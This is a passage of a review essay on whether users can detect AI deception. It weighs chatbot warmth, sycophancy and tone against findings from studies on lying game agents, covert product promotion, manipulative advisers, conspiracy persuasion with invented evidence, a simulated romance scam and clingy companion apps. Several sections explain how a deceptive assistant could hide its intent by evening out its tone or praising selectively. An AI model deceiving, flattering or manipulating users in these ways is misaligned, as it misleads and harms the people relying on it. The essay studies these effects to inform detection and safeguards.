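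If other answers had similar differences, the polite rewriting may have accidentally added a real cue. The experiment would then show that readers can use hints in the wording, not that politeness makes them better judges. A fairer test would give both groups the same false answer and add a fixed polite phrase to the beginning for one group.

"With respect" is also much more formal than "Amazing question!", creates distance, and often comes before a disagreement. So the two experiments don't necessarily conflict, since cheerful warmth could make people more accepting while stiff politeness makes them read more carefully. The chatbot in the study by Yazan and colleagues is much closer to what most people would call nice.

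### When flattery gives itself away

Friendliness can also arouse suspicion when it seems to have a motive. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot's tone was either complimentary, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or neutral. In each tone, it either presented both sides throughout or, after a balanced introduction, adopted the participant's opinion and argued for it.

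Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed that the chatbot seemed artificial, seemed insincere and was pretending in order to please its users. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to give an authenticity score from 1 to 7, so a low score indicates suspicion.

| Manner | Presented both sides | Adopted the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

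Changing its position made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral chatbot seem more authentic. This reversal was statistically significant (p = .033) but small. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so the evidence that the effect of agreement depended on the chatbot's manner is stronger than the evidence for either difference alone.

Sun and Wang also found indirect evidence that the chatbot's manner changed how agreement affected trust. They estimated that agreement, through its effect on perceived authenticity, reduced trust when the chatbot was complimentary and increased it when the chatbot was neutral. But compliments also made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, which was associated with higher trust.

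Participants' comments help explain the results. Of the people who used the complimentary chatbot that adopted their opinion, 26 expressed scepticism, which would be nearly half if the four groups were about equal in size. One compared it to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. A participant whose neutral chatbot had also adopted his opinion noticed that it agreed with him, but thought this was because he was making good points.

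When an AI agrees with a user in a plain tone, the user can assume it agrees because they are right. Most people like that explanation and have little reason to look for another. If the AI also praises them lavishly, a wish to please becomes a more obvious explanation for both the praise and the agreement. Sun and Wang draw on earlier research suggesting that friendly cues can accumulate until people start to see them as a strategy.

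An invented example shows how an assistant's manner could affect a user's suspicion. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that an assistant is a "pleaser", which always agrees with its users, and an 80% chance that it forms its own view and agrees half the time. Seeing it agree once raises the probability of a pleaser to 33%. Suppose also that 90% of pleasers and 30% of independent assistants give lavish praise when they agree. If the assistant gives lavish praise, the probability rises to 60%. If it agrees without lavish praise, the probability falls to 7%.

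A pleaser that wanted to avoid suspicion should therefore stop praising users. This is a problem for the contrast view, because the assistant that most deserves suspicion may have the least conspicuous manner. The example also depends on independent assistants giving less praise than pleasers. If developers trained every assistant to praise its users, praise would no longer distinguish pleasers from independent assistants, and the probability would stay at 33% after the assistant agreed. Uniform niceness would then make sycophancy harder to detect.

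The experiment has limitations. Participants gave the complimentary chatbot an average rating of 4.97 for how complimentary it was, and the neutral one 4.81. The difference was statistically significant but surprisingly small, given how different the chatbots' instructions were. The neutral chatbot was also more formal, which may have contributed to the results. The conversations averaged less than six minutes, which is too short to show whether people get used to flattery or grow tired of it.

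The chatbots also didn't change participants' opinions of driverless cars overall. Among people who started with a positive or negative opinion, 72.9% of those who used the neutral, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened it, compared with 67.9% of those who used the complimentary, agreeing one. In groups of this size, that gap is about three people. The results are better evidence about what makes a chatbot seem sincere than about what makes it persuasive.

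### Flattery between people and from machines

Research on people also suggests that flattery works until its purpose becomes obvious. In Hartwig and Bond's analysis, listeners were less suspicious of ingratiating speakers. Sun and Wang cite earlier evidence that people respond to compliments from a computer much as they do to compliments from a person. The social psychologist Edward Jones called the limit of flattery the ingratiator's dilemma. The more a flatterer needs someone's favour, the more likely the person being flattered is to see through the attempt to win it.

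As Kelley's principle would predict, differences in how someone treats people often reveal the motive. If an employee is charming to the manager and curt with everyone else, colleagues have good reason to think the charm is a tactic. An assistant that is equally charming to everyone provides no such contrast, even to someone who can see all its conversations.

An assistant's everyday friendliness is more like a waiter's smile. Customers know that smiling is part of the job, so they can enjoy it without taking it as evidence that the fish is fresh. If people treated an assistant's warmth this way, it would not affect whether they believed its answers. The results from Yazan and colleagues suggest that many people don't fully separate the two. One reason may be that an assistant's friendliness and its factual claims come in the same few sentences, whereas a diner can judge the fish separately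 from the waiter's smile.

People sometimes reject flattery from an AI. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. As Sun and Wang recount, the company said the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable". It acknowledged that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction had led to supportive but disingenuous replies.

The episode offers some support for the contrast view. Many users knew how ChatGPT normally sounded and noticed that it had become more effusive. People also posted examples online of the model praising plainly bad ideas, so users could see that its praise didn't depend on the quality of the idea.

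Users objected to praise that was obviously excessive and began suddenly. An update that made the model agree just as often in its usual tone might have attracted much less attention. Training aimed at user satisfaction is unlikely to have produced flattery that users disliked from the start. Many of the replies probably pleased the people who received them, and seemed insincere only when people compared them.

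### Warmth also changes the answers

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the researchers decided which answers were wrong and used the same facts in both versions. A developer who makes an assistant warmer doesn't have that control over what it writes, which creates a confound. If users of a warm assistant end up with more false beliefs, they may have been less careful, or the assistant may have told them more falsehoods.

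Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured the second effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the version of their study published in *Nature*. They trained five models to give warmer replies and tested each one before and after the training on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks and models. After warmth training, they rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on the misconceptions, 5.4 on the conspiracy theories and 4.9 on the trivia. The average increase, after adjusting for differences between models and tasks, was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

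When users included a false belief in their questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. On plain questions, the gap was 7.4 points. It rose to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness but no false belief, and fell to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. It did not change significantly when they were happy or angry.

A sad user might reasonably expect a gentler reply, so a gentle tone wouldn't seem like a warning sign. The sadness in the user's own message is a more useful warning sign in this case.

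To check whether any additional training would have caused these errors, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Training for coldness did not cause the consistent increase in errors that followed training for warmth.

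The warm models' replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and longer replies tended to be more accurate. But adjusting for length reduced the estimated effect of warmth only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The training also didn't make the models less capable in general. They did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which scored lower on a test of general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often.

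Instructing three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, sometimes had a similar effect. The effect was generally weaker and less consistent, although accuracy fell by up to 14 points when users stated a false belief. Product settings for warmth might also affect accuracy, but they may work differently, and the experiment did not test them.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the link between warmth and inaccuracy. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model trained on human writing may learn to associate warm language with avoiding contradiction. Alternatively, people who rate models' replies may reward warmth over correctness. Neither explanation makes the loss of accuracy inevitable, and the researchers suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

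Warmth can make an assistant give more wrong answers and make users more likely to accept them, and these effects would compound. Suppose a neutral assistant gives 15 wrong answers in 100 and a warm one gives 22, an increase similar to the average that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Suppose also that users accept 35% of the neutral assistant's wrong answers and 53% of the warm one's, as Yazan and colleagues estimate. Users would then accept about five wrong answers from the neutral assistant and about twelve from the warm one. Either effect alone would lead to about eight. The two studies used different models and questions, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a study that holds the answers constant can understate the harm of warmth.

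Warmth could therefore be a clue to an assistant's overall accuracy, even if it doesn't indicate whether a particular answer is right. In the main comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, the odds of an error were about 1.5 times as high for a warm model as for its original version. This gives a user some reason to choose the less warm of two otherwise similar assistants for factual questions. However, if a developer trained an assistant for both warmth and accuracy, its warmth could stop being a sign of more errors.

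### Errors, one-sided answers and lies

Most of these experiments did not involve an AI deceiving people for a purpose of its own. Ibrahim and colleagues studied factual errors and sycophancy, and did not show that the warm models were trying to mislead anyone. Yazan and colleagues generated answers until the model made a suitable mistake, then knowingly showed the incorrect answer to participants.

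Pak and colleagues' false answers are closer to lies than the word "hallucination" in their title suggests. The researchers asked commercial chatbots to write incorrect but plausible answers, so the invented architect of Hearst Castle was a deliberate fabrication. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the agreeing chatbot had instructions to emphasise the benefits of driverless cars and play down concerns with supportive users, and to discuss only limitations and risks with sceptical ones. Everything it wrote could be true, but the selection was misleading, which makes this deception by omission and framing, with the user's approval as the goal.

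In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. People whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more collaborative and more informative, and reported greater trust in AI, than those whose model argued against it.

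This is evidence that people can find a misleading assistant pleasant to deal with, but it does not show that a pleasant manner caused the trust, because the researchers varied which side the model took and not how warm it was. A model that explains why a suspicion may be justified might seem collaborative because it is exploring an idea with the user, while a model that argues against the suspicion has to keep disagreeing.

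The results on error probably do apply to deception in one respect. If two assistants write the same false sentence in the same tone, one by mistake and the other on purpose, a reader has no reason to react differently. Any extra readiness to believe a warm answer should therefore protect a lie as much as an honest mistake. The effect of warmth on c that Yazan and colleagues found could apply to both.

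Estimates of d′ are harder to transfer because a deceiver can choose what to lie about. The questions about dolphins and Hearst Castle had answers that anyone could look up, and the researchers decided in advance which answers would be false. A deceptive assistant could tell the truth about everything the user was likely to check and lie about a private document that only the assistant had read. It could also use what it knows about users to choose its tone, praising some and speaking plainly to those who distrust flattery.

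## How well do users spot an AI that misleads them on purpose?

Most of the experiments on warmth tested how people react to a chatbot's mistakes. Other researchers have given an AI a reason to mislead people and then checked whether anyone noticed. People may miss the deception because they never suspect it, or they may suspect it and still be unable to find it. A warning mainly helps with the first problem, so it matters what the researchers in each study told participants beforehand.

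### A game with one liar

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game that visitors to an Italian science festival played over three days. Two AI agents are the suspects, and the player knows exactly one of them may lie. The crime is an insulting email sent from the festival's account, a theft of bank passwords from a university, or a break-in by a villain disguised as a superhero. The player can ask each agent up to four typed questions and then chooses one to shut down.

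Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and neither saw the other's answers. The researchers told both to persuade the detective to keep them running. The honest agent had to tell the truth, while the deceptive one could lie whenever that helped it.

Players found the deceptive agent in 235 of the 415 games that reached a verdict, or 56.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but it is small. Since every player had to accuse one of the two agents, a general readiness to suspect (c) could not affect the result. In a choice between two, the share of correct answers, p, converts directly into sensitivity:

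d′ = √2 × z(p)

This gives a d′ of about 0.24, roughly as low as when people judge each other's statements, which they do correctly 54% of the time. The chance to question both suspects and compare several answers seems to have helped the players little.

### What gave the deceptive agent away

The deceptive agent did answer differently. Candussio and colleagues counted a few simple features in 2,269 answers:

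| Feature, per answer | Honest agent | Deceptive agent | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 | < .001 |
| Hedges, such as "perhaps" or "I don't remember" | 0.19 | 0.36 | < .001 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% | < .001 |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 | < .001 |
| Ellipses | 0.004 | 0.024 | .074 |

The p-values are only a rough guide because they were calculated as if answers from the same game were independent. A liar's answer is 1.8 times as likely to contain a hedge as an honest agent's. In this game, where each agent is equally likely to be the liar, one hedged answer raises the probability that an agent is lying from 50% to 64%. For an assistant that deceives in 5% of its answers, the same cue would raise the probability of deception only to 8.6%.

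The researchers then trained a simple classifier, a formula that gives each feature a weight, on word counts, hedges, question marks and ellipses. It identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of games not used in training, a d′ of about 0.98. Question marks were the most useful feature, followed by hedges. Even always picking the agent that used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time, slightly more often than the players were.

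Candussio and colleagues conclude that players did not use a reliable signal. But the classifier was trained on hundreds of games labeled with which agent was deceptive, and the differences are hard to see within one game. Players asked 5.5 questions on average, so they typically saw fewer than three answers from each agent. At the average rates, the deceptive agent would ask about one question back across those answers, and the honest agent about a third of a question. Few people would notice that one agent's answers were four words shorter.

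### What the players tried

Players used several sensible strategies, none of which clearly helped:

| Strategy | Share of games | Correct with it | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing an agent directly | 37.1% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Asking about a specific fact, such as an access log | 42.9% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| Asking what the other agent would say | 6.7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

Candussio and colleagues suggest that players who made accusations had already settled on a suspect and gave that agent an opportunity to deny everything convincingly. The gap of almost ten points could still be due to chance. Asking more questions didn't help either, since players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time.

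Levine's advice to check answers against facts works when the questioner knows something without the suspect realizing it, like the fingerprints on the briefcase. In RogueAI, both agents had the same case file as the player, who had no other evidence to compare with their answers, so the poor result for factual questions doesn't contradict his advice.

In 64.8% of games, the player asked both agents largely the same questions, and so could compare an honest answer with a possibly dishonest one. Yet players who did more of this were not significantly more accurate. They could see that the agents differed, but not which one was the honest baseline. A player who accused the agent with the longer answers, believing that liars talk too much, would usually have been wrong.

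This is a serious problem for the contrast view, because deception changed the agent's manner and comparison was easy, yet people gained little from the change. The game also limits how much damage proponents of the concealment view can claim. If the deceptive agent had answered in exactly the same manner as the honest one, and players had lost every clue they had, their accuracy would have fallen by less than seven points, compared with more than 25 for the classifier.

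The pilot tested one model, in Italian, on festival visitors whose experience with chatbots is unknown. The deceptive agent also had instructions to divert certain questions, so some of its counter-questions may have come from those instructions rather than from lying. An AI that deceived for its own reasons might show different signs.

The researchers also did not vary how friendly the agents were. The closest they came was the superhero case, where the instructions asked for a calm, kind tone from the honest agent and a calm, friendly one from the deceptive agent. Players were right in only 46.7% of those games, compared with 59.9% for the email case and 55.4% for the bank passwords. The concealment view predicts this lower accuracy, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = .14), and the superhero case also required the deceptive agent to keep up a false identity.

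A friendly assistant might also make the best cue in RogueAI, a question in the answer, less useful. The warm chatbot in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues ended every answer with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. If honest answers routinely end with a question, questions no longer help users identify the dishonest ones.

### Shoppers who didn't notice the sales pitch

Unlike RogueAI players, people who ask a chatbot what to read next generally aren't looking for a liar. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book, which they believed they would receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude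 Opus 4.5.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
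| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only the participants in the fourth row knew that the chatbot would promote certain books. Instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but only 22.3% of those who faced the undisclosed sales pitch reported any bias. Those who did identified the favoured books with an average accuracy of 80.1%.

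The figures imply that about 10% of people reported bias when the chatbot used neutral descriptions. Treating that version as the honest one gives a d′ of about 0.54 for noticing the sales pitch and a c of about 1.03. Participants were somewhat better at distinguishing the two versions than RogueAI players were at distinguishing the agents, but they needed a lot of evidence before they reported bias. The estimate is rough because the neutral chatbot also put sponsored books first, and some of the 10% may have noticed.

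The persuading chatbot's tone depended on whether a book was sponsored. It used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, and it wrote 67 more words about the sponsored ones. It gave other books more caveats and flat, perfunctory descriptions. There was almost no such difference in language in the neutral version.

A shopper could have compared the chatbot's enthusiastic tone about one book with its indifferent tone about the next within a single conversation. That contrast should make deception easy to spot, but most people missed it. They may have had a reasonable explanation for the contrast, since an honest bookseller also sounds keener on the book that suits the customer best. Enthusiasm for one title therefore isn't in itself a sign of a hidden motive.

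When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the models evened out their tone. The gap between sponsored and other books in how often they got a flat description fell from 42 percentage points to 8, and the gap in length fell from 67 words to 29. The detection score fell by almost half. By the same rough calculation as before, d′ dropped from 0.54 to about 0.25. This is good evidence for the concealment view, because steering was harder to notice when the models' tone was more even. But the models changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop came from tone alone.

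Hiding the sales pitch also reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about 20 points. Differences in the models' tactics and wording statistically accounted for most of that drop. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book after conversations that gave more caveats about rival books and described them more flatly. A model that was equally enthusiastic about every book would have had to give up these methods. This trade-off may help preserve uneven enthusiasm as a cue, although the hidden pitch still led far more people to sponsored books than the neutral chatbot did.

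An earlier study, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), likewise found that chatbots could shift shoppers' preferences without the shoppers noticing. Salvi and colleagues report that the effect did not differ significantly between the five models in any version, so it probably isn't specific to one company's product.

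### Advisers with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advice that could hurt people if they followed it in real life. The 233 participants imagined problems such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a cheap tracker with an expensive subscription or blaming oneself for the whole conflict.

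Participants rated the options, discussed them with an adviser based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One adviser tried to help, another had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. Participants thought the study was about personalised AI advice, and nobody warned them that the adviser might have a hidden goal.

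People moved to a harmful option in about 42% of the emotional problems with either manipulative adviser, compared with 12.8% for the helpful one. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative adviser, while the paper gives both 28% and 36% for the helpful one. The list of tactics made little difference to these rates.

Most people still called the manipulative advisers helpful, from 76% to 87% depending on the group. The researchers never asked whether the adviser had an ulterior motive, but some participants raised it in their written comments:

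| Adviser | Financial problems | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden goal | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

These are minimum figures, because others may have been suspicious without saying so. Each group had only about 39 people, so the percentages for emotional problems represent roughly one, three and four people. Even so, strikingly few objected to the emotional advice. People know that shops want their money, but they may be less likely to ask why an adviser would want them to avoid a friend.

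The adviser with the list mostly chose pleasant tactics, though nobody had told it to. On emotional problems, 45.8% of its replies tried to make the user feel good, and only 5.1% tried to make them feel guilty. A manipulative assistant may therefore not need to depart from an ordinary friendly manner, which would leave little of the contrast that the contrast view relies on.

### A misleading partner that people liked better

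Costello and colleagues ran experiments in which a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory. They stated in the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate, but did not disclose that they had told some models to build the strongest possible case for a theory and to invent evidence if necessary.

In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. Participants rated the two sides as follows:

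| Rating | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Biased rather than unbiased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The last row is the most worrying. More than a quarter of the checkable claims the model made in support of the theories were false, over twice the share among its claims against them, but people did not find the model any more biased. The false evidence may have helped its ratings, because invented facts are new to the listener.

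The model could mislead without lying. In a later experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. It could do this by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A user who checked each sentence separately would often find nothing wrong.

Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Frequent users resisted the accurate side as well as the misleading one, so the result looks more like general caution than a better ability to tell them apart. It is not evidence that long familiarity with how assistants sound helps people recognise one that is misleading them.

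### A week with a false friend

All of these conversations were short. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the early stage of a romance scam, in which a criminal spends weeks befriending someone before asking for money. For a week, 22 volunteers texted two partners every day. They thought both were people, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and told to deny being an AI.

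The human partners were university staff with six hours of training in scammers' methods. Both kinds of partner followed a similar plan for building trust, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) installed it when the AI asked, and four (18%) when the human asked. The volunteers also trusted the AI more overall (p = .007), with the clearest difference in emotional trust, and sent it roughly 70% to 80% of their messages.

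The study was small, and the two partners recommended different kinds of app, which may have affected how many people agreed. Real scammers have more practice than university staff and much more at stake. The AI was also more attentive, so its advantage may have come from effort as much as warmth. Volunteers described it as a good listener and always pleasant, and one called its company almost addictive.

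One volunteer briefly suspected that the agent was an AI because of "how nice and caring his answers are", and asked about it. The agent replied that it was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. The kindness was a clue because few people are that attentive to a new acquaintance every day. It would not help users spot deception by an ordinary assistant, because they expect the kindness and already know it comes from an AI.

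After the week, the researchers told the volunteers that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified which (a d′ of about 1.9). Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, saying the volunteers reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. But hindsight alone could not have told them which partner it was. They must have noticed real differences during the week but had no reason to suspect anyone.

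That makes the result almost the opposite of RogueAI's, where players knew there was a liar and mostly couldn't find it. But Gressel and colleagues' volunteers had to recognise an AI beside a human after a week of conversation, while RogueAI players had to tell one AI from another after a few answers. A user who knows that an assistant is an AI is more like the RogueAI players.

### Needy goodbyes and gentle ones

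If people notice when a chatbot stops sounding friendly, they should react more strongly to a manipulative message that sounds unpleasant than to one that sounds nice. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) test this fairly directly in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first said goodbye 1,200 times to chatbots in six companion apps, which offer friendship or emotional support. Five of the apps sometimes used manipulative messages to keep the user from leaving, and 37% of the replies from those five did so.

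Next, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five messages modelled on the apps' replies. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but had no warning that it might try to manipulate them. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated it.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Further messages sent by the user | Negative reactions among those who kept writing | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
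|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | – | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 4.1% | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 6.4% | 48 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 10.9% | 60 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 20.8% | 70 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 32.6% | 74 |

People objected to the needy and coercive messages much more than to the gentle ones. Users called the messages creepy or asked whether the chatbot was threatening them, and readers said they would warn others about the app. The message hinting that the chatbot had more to say had the largest effect on behaviour and drew almost no complaints. In the sampled replies to that message, every user expressed curiosity about what was coming.

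However, people could recognise the gentle tactics when asked. In the rating experiment, readers judged all five messages more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye, including the one that only promised another remark. Recognising the gentle tactics did not make them want to leave the app. So gentle and needy wording differed mainly in whether people minded the manipulation, or thought about it without a prompt, and less in whether they could see it.

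These results suggest that the contrast view is right about some changes in manner. Users notice when a companion turns clingy or hostile, and they would probably notice this even more readily in an assistant that is usually steady and pleasant. But a manipulative AI that stays pleasant avoids most of that reaction and manipulates more effectively. Not all of these messages are strictly deceptive. For example, "I want to say one more thing" misleads the user only if there is nothing worth staying for.

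Users' politeness also helped the chatbot. Of the users who kept writing, 42.8% replied courteously, and some reassured the companion that they would be back later. Three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. People who feel they should be polite to a nice chatbot may hesitate to challenge it even when they have doubts.

### Does it help to warn people?

Participants in most of these studies had no particular reason to be suspicious, so a warning seems an obvious remedy. How well a warning works depends a great deal on its content and the stakes.

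Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot. A label identifying the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. A label warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it less and consider it less objective. But that warning did not reliably change how much people believed they were in the right after the conversation, or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

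Warnings about political persuasion have done better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that telling people an AI may have motives to persuade or manipulate them cut its effect on their political attitudes by about half. The warning did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a standard "AI-generated" label with a notice, shown throughout the conversation, that the chatbot had instructions to change the user's opinion. The notice reduced persuasion.

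In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, by contrast, a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book lowered the share of people who chose a promoted book only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The detection score doubled, but only to 35.1%, even though the labels identified the right answer. Some people may have ignored the labels, and others may not have regarded openly labelled promotion as bias.

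Disclosure labels are easy to miss. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of chatbots that worked advertisements into their answers, 29 of the 60 people shown a disclosure neither noticed it nor clicked on it. The researchers had modelled it on the labels in Google's search results.

The results may differ because people discussing politics often have an opinion to defend, so a warning tells them what to resist. Someone who has just quarreled may want to hear that they were right, and someone choosing a novel may not care who paid for the recommendation. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others on average, and a reader who accepted one after a warning hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

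None of this shows that warnings make people better at telling deception from honesty. In the political experiments, a smaller change of opinion could mean that people discounted misleading arguments in particular, or everything the AI said. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention* calls for research on making people more discerning, not just more sceptical. A warning alone may achieve little, since RogueAI players had the clearest warning possible and did only slightly better than chance.

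Examples may help people detect deception more than warnings do. *Seamless Deception* (2026) tested whether people could tell when a language model was concealing information. Participants first saw labelled samples of the model's honest and concealing answers, then judged new ones. They were right 64% of the time when the model had been instructed to conceal information and 70% when it had been further trained to do so. If they mistook honest answers for concealing ones as often as the reverse, their d′ was roughly 0.7 and 1.0, well above the RogueAI players' 0.24.

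The comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks were different, but it fits the idea that people can learn from a speaker's manner once they know which examples are honest. However, automated classifiers had more trouble detecting the concealment that came from instructions as the models grew larger, so examples from an older model may be a poor guide to its successor.

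## Can software or fact-checking catch what tone does not reveal?

Someone who looks up a claim doesn't have to judge whether the speaker seems sincere. If people checked an assistant's answers this way, its friendliness would matter much less. But they have to decide to check, and a pleasant assistant may give them little reason to. Software could do some of the checking by analysing the wording of an answer or the activations of the model that wrote it.

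### Checking the claim

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a checking tool could offset the appeal of a chatty assistant. The 477 participants were told they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one prompt from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

The assistant's style was either more or less conversational. Some participants had no way to check the answer, and some saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong. The rest had a button that searched for supporting evidence. Some of them could ignore it, and others had to click it before continuing.

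People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain that a conversational style weakens the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or sense emotions. On this account, the assistant seems less like a machine, but not necessarily more honest.

According to McVerry, nearly half of the participants checked the answer when they had the choice, and those who checked were less likely to accept the false claims. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, so the icon alone was not enough to lower it. Similarly, in an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a warning about sycophancy stayed above the chat throughout but lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by only 0.11 standard deviations.

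People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the tool may not account for the whole effect. Because everyone received false information, the experiment also can't show whether checking made people better at telling true answers from false ones.

A rough calculation shows how much a tool like this could reduce the influence of tone. In the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a typical participant rejected 65% of a neutral chatbot's wrong answers and 47% of a warm one's. Suppose half of all users check every answer and then reject 90% of the wrong ones, whatever the tone. Users overall would reject 77.5% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and 68.5% of the warm one's. Warmth would have half the effect, because it would influence only the people who don't check. This assumes that warmth doesn't discourage checking, and Yazan and colleagues found no significant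 sign that it did.

Even careful checking would miss some deception, such as a lie about a document only the assistant has read or a misleading selection of true facts.

Another AI can help with the checking, but people may not learn much from it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real and discussed them with an AI system. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%.

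### Software that judges the wording

Programs that detect lies in text usually learn from examples. Researchers collect statements labelled true or deceptive, convert each one into numbers (for instance, by counting certain kinds of words), and train a classifier to separate the two groups. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of this research on human deception and combined the results of 3,653 classifiers.

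The classifiers' average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies. If they did equally well on lies and truths, that is a d′ of about 1.3, compared with 0.24 for human judges. A classifier this accurate would still produce many false alarms where lies are rare. Among 2,000 statements of which 100 are lies, it would flag about 74 lies and 486 truths, so only 13% of flagged statements would be lies.

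Loconte and colleagues argue that accuracy has a ceiling of about 70–75%, partly because methods in which people score statements by hand reach about 70%. But that 70% is an average, which doesn't set an upper limit, and some classifiers have done much better. However, a high score can come from a flaw in the data. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trained version of the language model Llama 3.1 correctly classified 92% of a set of hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from websites such as TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid writers, so the model may have learned to tell the two groups of writers apart. When smartphone owners wrote both the true and the false reviews, a model trained on those reviews was right 73% of the time.

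More complex software hasn't raised the average much. In the review, large language models did 1.2 percentage points worse than simpler statistical models, perhaps because researchers usually gave them instructions instead of training them for the task. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the review provides little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

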